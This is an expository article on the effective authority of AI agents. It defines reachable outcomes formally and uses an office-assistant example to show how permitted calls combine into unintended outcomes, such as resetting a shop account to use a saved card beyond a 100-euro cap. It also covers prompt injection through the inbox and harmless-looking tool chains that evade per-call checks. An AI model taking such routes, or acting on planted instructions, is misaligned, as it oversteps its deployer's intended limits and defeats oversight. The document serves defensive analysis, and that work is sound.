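# Effective authority of AI agents: defining what an agent can do by the outcomes it can reach

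## Permissions and the effects they lead to

The effective authority of an AI agent is the range of outcomes it can cause, directly or through the people and programs that respond to it. Its permissions are the tools and data it may use. People who deploy agents usually describe an agent by its permissions, because these are in a settings file that anyone can read, whereas outcomes are harder to list. Computer security researchers distinguished permissions from effective authority in ordinary programs long before AI agents existed.

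An AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out the model's requests. The software gives the model a description of each available tool, which is an outside program such as one that searches a database or sends mail. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details. The software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model takes into account when it writes its next request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines tool calls broadly enough to include both looking up a calendar entry and paying an invoice. It also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published for one standard, the Model Context Protocol, between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on things rather than look them up.

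A permission is the right, recorded in a system's settings, to make a given call or use a given resource directly. An administrator can see from the settings that an agent may send mail and may not delete files, but not what effects the mail will have.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI systems will keep getting more capable and propose to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Anyone who wants to limit an agent's power rather than its capability needs a way to say how much power it has.

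### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, gave the security distinction between permissions and authority its present wording. A program's permissions determine which actions it may perform on the objects it can access directly, such as files or other programs. Its authority covers the effects it can cause, either by using its own permissions or by interacting, in permitted ways, with other programs that have permissions of their own. Miller and Shapiro adapted the idea from a 1979 paper by Bishop and Snyder, who had separated *de jure* from *de facto* transfers of information.

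Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives an example with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to the file in which a Unix computer lists its user accounts. Bob does not, but Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice copies any text Bob requests into the file. Bob therefore has the authority to change the account list, although the permission settings list no such right. Part of that authority comes from the arrangement of permissions (Bob can talk to Alice, and Alice can write to the file) and part from Alice's behaviour. If Alice discarded Bob's messages, Bob would have the same permissions but no authority over the file.

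Nobody in this example breaks the system's rules. Miller counts only effects that occur through permitted routes, and excludes side channels, such as a program leaking a secret through the timing of its work. The effects of a bug in Alice would still count, since the bug is part of how Alice behaves, but those of a hole in the underlying operating system would not.

Miller adds that permission is relative to a frame of reference, whereas authority is invariant. For example, sending mail is one permission to the person who configures an agent, but to the person who runs the mail server it is a set of passwords, network connections and files, each with its own permission. The same message reaches the recipient's inbox under either description. This is a fairly strong reason to describe agents by their effects, because such a description still holds when engineers split or merge the agent's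 tools.

Everyday English barely separates "permission" from "authority". In *Permity*, a thread on the cap-talk mailing list for specialists in this kind of access control, Nicol (2026) proposed merging them into a single new term with qualifiers. Alan Karp replied on the list that the proposal missed the distinction, and gave what may be the clearest short example of it. Suppose a file holds the text of your home page, and only the administrator and the web server have permission to read it. Judging by permissions alone, you could safely keep secrets in that file. But when a visitor requests the page, the server uses its own permission to read the file and normally sends the contents back. The visitor therefore has the authority to see the file's contents without having permission to read it, and that authority would change if the server's behaviour did.

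A web server is meant to show people files that they have no permission to read directly. A gap between permission and authority is normal in any system where programs do things for each other, and most of the gap is intentional.

Matt Rice objected in the same thread that "has authority" sounds like "is authorized", and would have preferred "ability". Karp agreed but kept the word because the people Karp deals with already use it. In this technical sense, then, having authority does not imply that anyone approved it. Miller, also in the thread, thought the words were fine but the distinction hard to teach, and complained that even specialists wrongly say authority is about reachability. Miller did not elaborate, but the example of Alice and Bob suggests the problem with that description. A chain of permissions connects Bob to the account file regardless of what Alice does with Bob's messages,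 but whether Bob can change anything depends only on Alice's behaviour. Which programs connect to which is therefore a different question from which states of the world an agent can bring about.

A list of permissions can also overstate what an agent can do. Rice described systems in which someone has permission to do something but no access to the resource it requires. Miller had said that permission never exceeds authority. They seem to be using "permission" differently. Miller is right if it means a working ability to make a call, because making the call is already an effect. But if it means an entry in the settings, that entry may refer to a service that has shut down. Administrators mostly have the settings to go by, so they can overlook outcomes an agent can cause and worry about ones it can't.

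### The confused deputy

Some authority is granted intentionally, and some is not. Rob Meijer, also on cap-talk, explains this with a borrowed car. If I lend you my car, I'm happy for you to drive your pregnant wife to the hospital, but you can also drive it into the canal. I never intended that, but I have no technical means of lending you a car that can only be driven to the hospital. The outcomes the lender means to make possible are the intended authority, and any others the borrower can cause are excess authority.

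*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the best-known case of excess authority in computing, which Hardy calls a "nearly true story". It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used, in a file in its own directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing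 records.

The compiler is the confused deputy, a program that ends up using its own rights for someone who lacks them. *Capabilities* (2023), a set of course slides from Aarhus University, restates the case in Miller's terms: the customer had no permission to write to the billing file but did have the authority to do so.

In Hardy's account, the obvious repairs work badly. The programmers could stop the compiler from writing outside the customer's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. They could stop it from writing debugging output to the compiler's own directory, but that directory's name did not exist when they wrote the code, and some customer might have legitimate access to it. They could block the billing file by name, but it was not the only sensitive file there. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone granted the licence, and noticing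 the problem would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two sources. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. If customers must supply a token instead of a file name, they cannot supply one for the billing file, because they never had one.

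In the cap-talk thread, Miller classed the confused deputy as one of many kinds of excess authority bug, in which a participant has more authority than intended. This classification draws attention to how much authority the participant has rather than how the deputy is tricked. At Tymshare, every customer who could run the compiler could destroy the billing records, even before anyone thought of doing so, and an audit based only on past incidents would have missed this until it happened.

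Surapani and colleagues point out that the problem returns with AI agents, because the user who asks for a task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. Their example of a resource that is also a risk is an inbox, which the agent reads to do its work and strangers can write to. In a prompt injection, someone plants text that the model treats as an instruction, and the agent acts on it with its user's rights. Hardy's compiler received the customer's file name and the name of its own statistics file by different routes, but a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. This makes it harder to tell on whose behalf the agent is making a given tool call.

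### Least privilege and least authority

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) laid down the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Under the principle of least authority, a program should be able to cause only the effects its job requires.

Miller says it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant permission or authority by "privilege", and that the difference is enormous. Bob has no permission to touch the account file, so he passes a check of permissions, but he fails a check of authority.

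Miller uses the card game Solitaire as an example of ordinary practice. The game needs some memory and processor time, a window to draw in, the player's clicks and a file for the score. But on the widely used operating systems of 2006, it could do everything its user could do, so a corrupted copy could delete the user's files or search the user's mail for something to sell. It wouldn't have to trick a deputy, because the program itself had far more authority than a card game needs.

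The authority a program needs depends partly on how other programs pass it its work. Miller compares two Unix commands that can copy one file into another with identical results. With `cp`, the user supplies two file names and `cp` opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and passes them over, so `cat` needs access only to those two files. Designers of tools for agents face the same choice. A payment tool that accepts any account number needs much more authority than one that can only settle an invoice somebody has already approved.

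Narayanan and Kapoor list least privilege, which they describe as giving each actor access to the minimum resources its tasks need, among the established techniques that could keep AI systems under control. Taken literally, this limits an agent's permissions. They want to limit its power, and whether least privilege does that depends on what the agent can achieve through the direct and indirect effects of its permitted calls.

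### The office assistant

Suppose a small firm deploys an AI agent as an office assistant, to answer routine mail and keep the place supplied. The settings give it four permissions:

- read one mailbox;
- fill in and submit forms on websites;
- send mail;
- place orders of up to 100 euros each.

The list is modest, and an administrator could check it in under a minute. The 100-euro limit looks like a sensible precaution.

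The four permissions neither mention nor rule out that the assistant could make the firm lose 5,000 euros, bind it to a contract that nobody there has read, or cut off a colleague's access to an account. The same is true of a stranger causing any of this by sending the right message to the mailbox. Whether these outcomes are possible depends on what shops, websites and colleagues do with what the assistant sends them, and on what we count as an outcome.

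## Defining the reachable set exactly

Whether the office assistant can lose the firm 5,000 euros depends on which states of the world can follow from which. Computer scientists have a standard way to write this down, and it needs five things:

- **States.** Each is a description of everything that matters at one moment, such as the firm's bank balance, the contents of the mailbox and the contracts in force. Call the present state s₀.
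- **Available calls, A(s).** These are the tool calls the agent can make in state s, including the option of making none.
- **Other moves, E(s).** These are the things everyone and everything else can do in that state. A shop can accept or refuse an order, and a colleague can answer a mail or ignore it.
- **A transition rule, δ.** If the agent makes call a and the others make moves e, the next state is δ(s, a, e).
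- **A limit, H,** on the number of steps.

The reachable set grows outward from the present state, one step at a time:

R(0) = {s₀}

R(n+1) = R(n) ∪ { δ(s, a, e) : s ∈ R(n), a ∈ A(s), e ∈ E(s) }

After H rounds, R(H) contains every state that some sequence of at most H calls can lead to. An outcome such as "the firm has lost at least 5,000 euros" covers many states, and it is reachable if R(H) contains at least one of them.

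The agent's permissions appear only in A(s). Everything else describes the agent's surroundings, so two firms can give an assistant the same four permissions and get very different reachable sets. A(s) also depends on the state. If a colleague answers an email from the assistant by raising its order limit to 1,000 euros, the assistant can make more calls in the next state. The procedure continues from there, so it needs no special treatment for access the agent gains along the way.

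This is reachability between states rather than between programs, so it avoids the mistake Miller complained about on the cap-talk list. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of Miller's two terms for a small programming language, with bounds labelled current, eventual, behavioural and topological. Current and eventual bounds differ in how much time the program has. A topological bound depends only on which programs can contact which others, while a behavioural bound also depends on what each program does when contacted. R(H) is an eventual, behavioural bound.

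The formula still leaves much unspecified, and its result for the same agent can vary enormously depending on how we fill in the details.

### Possible and guaranteed outcomes

R(H) includes a state if *some* moves by the others lead to it. A colleague could sign whatever arrives by mail, and the bank could pay out on a forged request, so possible reach in this sense covers nearly everything the firm's staff and suppliers could do between them. If we instead require that the outcome occur no matter what the others do, almost nothing is left. The assistant can't guarantee even a 10-euro order of paper, because the shop may have run out.

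*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, a 2002 paper by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman on systems of interacting programs, calls these two readings collaborative and adversarial possibility. Its models have the same parts as the definition above, with the agent and the others as players who each choose a move at every step. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇X means that the players in group A have a strategy that eventually leads to X, however the remaining players move. A strategy picks each move based on the history so far, so the group can adapt.

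Economists studying votes had reached much the same idea earlier. In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982), Moulin and Peleg describe a committee by its effectivity function, which records, for each group of members and each set of outcomes, whether the group can force the final outcome to lie in that set. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, extended this to processes with many steps. For a single round, a group can guarantee X if

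∃σ ∀τ : o(σ, τ) ∈ X

where σ is a joint strategy for the group, τ is a joint strategy for everyone else and o(σ, τ) is the resulting state. Possible reach is the same formula with ∃τ in place of ∀τ.

Pauly points out that with one agent it is enough to list the states the agent can bring about, but with several agents we need sets of states. An agent can often guarantee that the outcome will be in a set without being able to guarantee any particular state in it. For example, the assistant can submit an order form to a shop that always replies, which guarantees that the firm receives either a confirmation or a refusal, but the assistant can't choose which.

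Sets can also describe what an agent is *supposed* to be able to do. *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) presents a theory by Gärdenfors in which a group has a right to a set of outcomes if it is legally entitled to have the final state lie in that set. Under mild conditions, a complete list of such rights is an effectivity function. A deployer could therefore specify an agent's intended authority in the same form as its guaranteed reach and compare the two entry by entry.

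An example from Alur and colleagues works much like an approval step. A train is in one of four states: outside a gate, waiting after a request to enter, holding permission, or inside. The train can request entry, and can enter once it has permission. The gate controller can grant, deny or delay a request. To find the states from which the train can guarantee entry, we start with "inside" and repeatedly add any state from which the train can guarantee that its next state is already in the set. This adds "holding permission" but not "waiting", because the controller may deny the request. The procedure ends there, since no other state qualifies. If we treat the controller as the train's partner, "waiting" and "outside" are added too, and a train that starts outside can be inside in three steps.

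Requiring a manager's approval for orders therefore takes them out of an agent's guaranteed reach but leaves its possible reach unchanged. Possible reach is the same whether the manager reads every order carefully or approves them all.

An agent may be unable to guarantee an outcome even when nobody else can block it. Alur and colleagues give a case in which two players move simultaneously and X happens only if their moves match, so neither player can force X or prevent it. If the players take turns, as they do in an approval step, either one player can force X or the other can prevent it.

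*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach that is easier to apply to real software. For each outcome, it identifies the smallest groups of participants who could bring it about together. The paper examines 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, against a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder. Switching Codex from a mode in which it asks the user for approval to one with full access raises the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599. But the share of the list that the agent can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%, because in approval mode 279 of the 597 outcomes also require the user.

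Chen and colleagues count a group as able to succeed "alone" if it can do so in at least one of the situations a configuration allows, so "alone" is still weaker than "guaranteed". But it is probably more useful than either extreme for someone choosing a setting.

### Thresholds, horizons and the ordering tool

Between "possible" and "guaranteed" there are probabilities. Replace the others' moves with P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent makes call a in state s. *HyperMCTS* (2026), a paper on planning by language-model agents, models an agent with tools in this way, with a step limit H and with transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. An outcome X is then in reach at threshold p if

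max over σ of Pr(X occurs within H steps | σ) ≥ p

where σ ranges over the agent's strategies.

The assistant's ordering tool shows how much the reachable set depends on p and H. The assistant may spend up to 100 euros an order. Suppose a run has room for twenty orders, for a total of up to 2,000 euros. Suppose also that each order independently has a 10% chance of being stopped by a shop, the bank or a colleague, and that a stop ends the run. The chance that n orders in a row go through is then 0.9ⁿ.

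| Orders | Total spent (euros) | Chance that all go through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 600 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 700 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 50%, the assistant can reach only six orders, which total 600 euros. At 10%, it can reach all twenty, which total 2,000 euros. If we require a guarantee, it can reach none, because somebody may stop the first one. None of these totals matches the 100 euros in the settings.

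How much the assistant can spend also depends heavily on what happens after a stop. If a stop blocks one order and the assistant can carry on with the next, the chance that at least 18 of the twenty orders go through is 0.68, so 1,800 euros are in reach at the 50% threshold. That is three times as much as before, even though stops are just as likely.

The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Fifty percent is reasonable for judging whether the assistant can be relied on to restock the kitchen, but much too high for judging whether it could ruin the firm. Under the earlier rule that a stop ends the run, but without the limit of twenty orders, losing 5,000 euros would take fifty orders in a row without a stop. The probability of that is about 0.5%, which most people would call out of reach. But if a large company ran 1,000 such assistants and all of them tried to spend as much as possible,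 the chance that at least one would reach 5,000 euros would be above 99%.

A horizon of twenty orders is short by current standards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, classes plans of 5 to 30 actions as short, as in customer service, and plans of 50 to 500 or more as long, as in software engineering. According to the survey, existing methods cannot verify the long plans. H also has to cover the whole period the deployer cares about. If a firm restarts its assistant every morning, the assistant can place another twenty orders each day, but the restart does not recover money already spent.

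### What a model is able to find

The formula takes the maximum over every possible strategy, including some that an agent could follow only by luck. The assistant is allowed to fill in forms on websites, and the bank's login page is a form. Some sequence of calls enters the finance director's password, so R(H) includes the state in which the assistant is logged in, even if it doesn't know the password. A probability threshold alone doesn't remove this state, because one strategy is to type exactly that password. We have to treat the password as unknown and require a strategy to do well across all the strings it might be. Twenty guesses at a random password of ten letters and digits then succeed with a probability below one in 10¹⁶.

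A strategy may use only what the agent can observe. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, shows that this limits even a perfect reasoner. Suppose an agent places an order and receives only a timeout. The shop may have accepted the order and its reply got lost, or the order may never have arrived. The agent can't tell which happened, so no strategy can guarantee exactly one order. If it tries again, the firm may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the firm may get nothing. If the tool treats a repeated request as the same request, the agent can safely try again. Wang tested changes of this kind with models from three families, keeping the tasks and the underlying system fixed. Tools that dealt explicitly with the effects of a call cut duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. A tool's designer can thus change what an agent can reliably bring about without changing what it is allowed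 to do.

We can restrict the strategies further, to those that a particular model is able to find. This gives a smaller set, which grows when someone installs a better model, whereas the set for all strategies stays the same. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, have a vocabulary for the difference. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to an AI system, such as internet access, and they distinguish three sets of behaviours:

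- *Absolute capabilities* are what the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A model sitting in cold storage is still absolutely capable of holding a conversation.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system without internet access isn't contextually capable of browsing the web.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is. GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator.

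Reachable capabilities come closest to the version of the reachable set that depends on the model, but they are behaviours rather than outcomes. Writing a persuasive mail is a behaviour, and whether it gets the firm into a contract depends on who reads it. To work out what a given agent could actually achieve, you need both the model's absolute capabilities, which don't depend on its tools, and the reachable set for all strategies, which depends on the tools and surroundings but not the model. You also need to fix the agent's settings, auxiliary tools, and limits on how much computation the model may use, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls the operational context.

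Researchers use these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can carry out with its tools, and counts the system's components and design as affordances.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) build on Sharkey and colleagues' definition of affordances. They argue that policymakers can't yet rely on limiting capabilities, because researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and at what level. They recommend limiting a system's affordances, its permissions and the circumstances of its deployment. They distinguish affordances from permissions. A system may have technical access to a social media site but no permission to post there, or the reverse. A(s) includes only calls for which the agent has both access and permission.

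Stix and colleagues advise deployers to consider every action that each affordance could enable, and the harm each action could do. Taken literally, following this advice means finding the reachable set under all strategies. They also want deployers to allow for future systems that persuade their users to grant more access. Under the definition above, such persuasion is another path to a state where the agent can make more calls.

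The set of outcomes reachable by any strategy that uses only what the agent can observe seems the better basis for deciding what to permit. Firms often replace models and may leave the permissions alone, so a limit that relies on the present model's weaknesses can fail without anyone changing the settings. This set is too pessimistic for estimating the risk this month, which requires knowing which strategies the model in use can find.

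### Outcomes that would happen anyway

R(H) also contains states that the agent does not cause. The firm's rent leaves its account on the first of every month, so "the landlord has the rent" is in the reachable set of even an agent with no tools. If effective authority is what an agent can cause, its definition must exclude such outcomes.

In alternating-time logic, when the group A is empty, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩◇X means that X eventually happens whatever anyone does. Removing every such X from the list of outcomes the agent can bring about would still leave too much on it. If the assistant can cancel the rent payment, the payment is not inevitable, so it stays on the list even though the assistant only has to do nothing for it to happen.

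Comparing with a run in which the agent makes no calls works better, but not if we simply take one set of possible states away from the other. The finance director could lose 5,000 euros without any help. That loss is therefore possible with or without the assistant, and it would drop off the list even if the assistant could easily cause it. It is better to subtract probabilities:

effect on X = max over σ of Pr(X | σ) − Pr(X | no calls)

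Suppose the office gets its paper in 70% of weeks if the assistant does nothing, because a colleague remembers to order it, and in 95% of weeks if the assistant does its best. Both probabilities are above the 50% threshold, but the assistant contributes 25 percentage points. The formula also covers prevention, since an assistant that can cancel payments can make the outcome "the landlord doesn't have the rent" much more likely.

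When deciding which calls to permit, I would compare the assistant with an idle one, since the question is what the calls add. The right comparison for deciding whether to deploy an assistant at all is what the firm would have done without it. The firm might have hired a temp, who would have ordered the paper and could also have overspent.

### How finely to describe outcomes

Two states count as different outcomes only if their descriptions differ. In Alur and colleagues' models, every state has labels, such as "request" or "in gate", and a formula can refer only to these labels.

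If each of the twenty orders costs exactly 100 euros and the description records only the total spent, there are 21 possible outcomes, from 0 to 2,000 euros. If it also records which of 1,000 products each order was for, there are 10⁶⁰ ways to complete all twenty. The permission and the firm's loss are the same under both descriptions. A count of outcomes therefore means little unless we know what description it is based on. This matters for any attempt to measure the size of the set.

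The level of detail also affects which outcomes pass a threshold. If the description includes the minute of delivery, and no minute has more than a 1% chance, no outcome passes a threshold of 50%, even if the parcel is almost certain to arrive that week. Thresholds make sense only for outcomes broad enough to matter to somebody.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by declaring their outcomes in advance. For each of the 599 outcomes, they specify a protected target, the conditions, and a test for whether the outcome has occurred. In their banking example, the outcome is that compensation has arrived in the client's account, while requesting and approving the payment are only contributions.

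The results for OpenCode depend on what the list of outcomes records. OpenCode's Plan configuration blocks the ordinary file editor but leaves the agent a shell, which it can use to change the same files. Because the list records whether a file has changed and not which tool changed it, Plan has the same 537 outcomes as the less restricted Build configuration. A list that separated edits by tool would have made Plan look like a real restriction. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the shell, and it has 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the other modes.

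An assessment based on a declared list of outcomes ignores any outcome nobody thought of. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation on the grounds that no finite assessment could cover everything a general-purpose system might affect.

### Whether everything is reachable in the end

An obvious objection is that, given unlimited steps, all agents can reach almost any outcome, so we learn nothing about any of them from the reachable set. An agent that can send mail, for example, can ask for help, earn money, hire people and try again whenever it fails.

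For possible reach this is often true, since one cooperative reply at each stage is enough. With probabilities, it holds if the agent can try again after failing and its chance of success per attempt doesn't shrink towards zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. At q = 1%, 69 attempts give a better than even chance.

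It fails if a refusal ends the run. With the original ordering tool, the chance of spending 5,000 euros stays at about 0.5% however many steps we allow. It also fails if something caps the outcome, such as a bank account with 3,000 euros in it and no overdraft. And it fails if people grow wary quickly enough. Suppose the first attempt to persuade a colleague has a 10% chance of success, and each refusal halves the chance for the next. Then the chance of ever succeeding is only about 19%, even with unlimited attempts.

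Alur and colleagues' train example shows what the objection would need in the case of guaranteed reach. A train that keeps requesting entry has no guarantee of getting in, because the controller can deny every request. Entry is guaranteed once they add a fairness condition, under which a controller who faces requests infinitely often must also grant them infinitely often. A weaker condition, which obliges the controller to act only on a request that stays open indefinitely, isn't enough, because each denial closes the request and the train must ask again. In practice, a persistent agent will eventually get past a reviewer who occasionally lets a bad request through at random, but not past a fixed rule that refuses the same request every time.

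A limit on steps answers the objection well only for short tasks. At a 1% chance of success per attempt, the probability of at least one success is 18% over 20 attempts but 99% over 500, and 500 actions is within the survey's range for long plans. Raising the threshold helps little at that point, and nobody would want a high threshold for serious harms anyway. Ending the run after a refusal, or capping the total at the bank, does more than a step limit or a higher threshold.

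Agents that could eventually reach almost any outcome still differ in how long they would need. For a given outcome and threshold, we can measure this by finding the smallest H at which the outcome becomes reachable. Colleagues have far more opportunity to notice a problem if an assistant needs 500 steps to lose the firm 5,000 euros than if it needs five.

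## How separate tools and agents combine

Building the reachable set one state at a time soon becomes impractical, because forty true-or-false facts about the firm already allow over a trillion states. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses an approximation that takes much less computation. It keeps a single list of what an agent has or can do, and adds an item whenever items already on the list together make it available. The final list, when nothing more can be added, is the closure of the starting set.

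Spera calls the items capabilities, using the word more broadly than Hardy's paper, where it meant a token for a file. Here a capability may be a tool, a service, a password or a process in which people take part.

Each rule has the form (S, T), which means that an agent with every capability in S also gets every capability in T. In a diagram, each capability is a node and each rule is a hyperedge, an arrow that can start from several nodes at once. The closure cl(A) of a starting set A is the smallest set that contains A and, for every rule (S, T), contains T if it contains S.

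The closure does not count steps and assumes that a rule works whenever its prerequisites are present, so it is closest to possible reach without a step limit.

### The closure of the office assistant

The assistant starts with four capabilities: the mailbox, web forms, sending mail, and orders of up to 100 euros. Suppose the firm also has an account with an online shop, that the shop sends password-reset links to the assistant's mailbox, and that somebody once saved the company card in the account. Four rules are enough to show how the algorithm works:

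1. mailbox + web forms → reset account
2. reset account → saved payment card
3. saved payment card + web forms → orders above 100 euros
4. payroll password + director's phone → changes to salary payments

For rule 1, the assistant fills in the shop's "forgot your password" form and opens the link that arrives.

Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter, which starts at the number of capabilities the rule requires. It also keeps a worklist of unprocessed capabilities, which initially contains the whole starting set. It takes one capability at a time off the worklist and subtracts one from the counter of every rule that requires it. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds the rule's result to the closure and, if the result is new, to the worklist.

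| Capability processed | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | New capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| mailbox | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| web forms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | reset account |
| sending mail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| orders up to 100 euros | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| reset account | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | saved payment card |
| saved payment card | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | orders above 100 euros |
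| orders above 100 euros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | |

The worklist is now empty, and the closure has seven members. They include orders above the cap but not changes to salary payments.

If we start with the mailbox but not the web forms, the counter for rule 1 stops at 1 and nothing new appears. If we start with the web forms but not the mailbox, rules 1 and 3 each lack one condition. Neither alone gives the assistant the reset account, the card or the large orders.

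Even if an administrator withdrew the ordering tool to prevent overspending, the assistant could still place orders above 100 euros on the shop's website. The cap applies only to orders placed through the tool.

The algorithm is fast because it adds each capability to the worklist at most once and lowers each counter at most once per prerequisite. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k prerequisites per rule, the number of steps grows in proportion to n + mk. For 10,000 capabilities and 100,000 rules with up to three prerequisites each, this is about 310,000 steps, which take a computer well under a second.

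This speed depends on capabilities being permanent. Since nothing ever leaves the list, using one rule never prevents the use of another, so the algorithm doesn't have to search through different orders of events. Each rule is a Horn clause, a statement of the form "if p and q, then r". In 1976, van Emden and Kowalski described how to compute everything that follows from such clauses. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that computing the closure is the same task as running a program in a simple fragment of Datalog, a database query language. Methods from database research therefore apply here too, including ones for updating the result when a rule changes.

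### Safe sets with an unsafe union

Suppose we declare some capabilities forbidden, and call a starting set safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule, u₁ + u₂ → f:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe

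For example, suppose the firm forbids orders above 100 euros. It gives the mailbox to one agent and the web forms to another, and reviews each agent separately. Both agents pass, but if they can exchange messages, they can place the forbidden orders together.

A graph of pairwise links can't represent two safe sets, A and B, whose union is unsafe. In such a graph, a link from u to v means that u alone is enough for v. If f is reachable from the union, some path leads to it from a single node in A or B, so the set containing that node was already unsafe by itself. When reaching f requires both u₁ and u₂, linking each of them to f wrongly marks each as unsafe alone, while drawing neither link wrongly marks the union as safe.

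Spera admits that one can add an artificial node for "u₁ and u₂ together". But either somebody must decide in advance which combinations need a node, or the program that reads the graph must treat such nodes specially, in which case the graph is no longer an ordinary graph.

Spera concludes that any architecture that relies only on checks of its components is incomplete, however carefully people design the components. This holds for a check that approves every component that is safe by itself, but a stricter check can work. The firm chooses one safe set of capabilities, M, for all its agents and approves an agent only if all its capabilities belong to M. Any combination of approved agents then stays within M and is safe. In the example, nobody gets web forms as long as some agent has the mailbox. The firm therefore gives up harmless uses of web forms, and somebody has to look at the whole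 system to choose M.

Checking pairs of tools is a common compromise. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a policy that specifies, for any two tools, whether an agent may use the second after the first. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) measures how often pairs are a problem among 1,520 skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) from the public repository ClawHub. A scanner compared 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills with 10 forbidden patterns and flagged 22.25% of the pairs. A human then audited a sample of 200 matches between a pair and a pattern, from which the paper estimates that about 18% of the flagged matches were real risks.

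Checking capabilities in pairs misses any outcome that requires three at once. Extending the checks to larger combinations scales badly, because 651 skills make 211,575 pairs and 45.8 million triples. The closure avoids both problems because we run it once on everything a particular agent has, and it finds combinations of any size, provided that the rules for them are on the list.

Studies including *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), *Runaway Reaction* (2026) and *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) show that attackers can lead agents to harmful outcomes through tool calls or skills that each look harmless.

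### Semantic privilege escalation

In ordinary software, privilege escalation usually means exploiting a flaw to gain rights the system never granted. The assistant's route to the company card exploits no flaw. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls this semantic privilege escalation. It occurs when each tool call in an agent's sequence has an authorized effect, but the combined effect exceeds the scope somebody intended to authorize. Access controls that check each call separately can't detect it.

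The definition requires a written statement of the intended authority, which most firms have never produced. It also covers only sequences that an agent has carried out, but the closure can show beforehand that such a sequence exists.

Other papers define escalation differently. *Conflux* (2026) defines it at the level of a single action, which escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it had no right to take it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines escalation as any action beyond what the user's request requires.

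Suppose the assistant resets the shop account and orders a 500-euro chair. If a stranger's email prompted this, it is escalation under all three definitions. If instead the office manager asked for the chair, has the right to spend 500 euros, and was the only person who influenced the agent, it is not escalation under the definition in *Conflux*. It might not be under the definition based on the user's request either, since the request required a 500-euro order. It is still escalation under Chu's definition if the firm meant the assistant to spend at most 100 euros at a time. Chu's definition is the most useful of the three for effective authority because it compares the outcome of the calls with what the deployer intended.

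### Joint requirements in recorded tool use

A graph of pairwise links would usually be good enough if tools rarely depended on each other jointly. Spera examined 900 trajectories (recorded sequences of tool calls) from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint, or conjunctive, dependency in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

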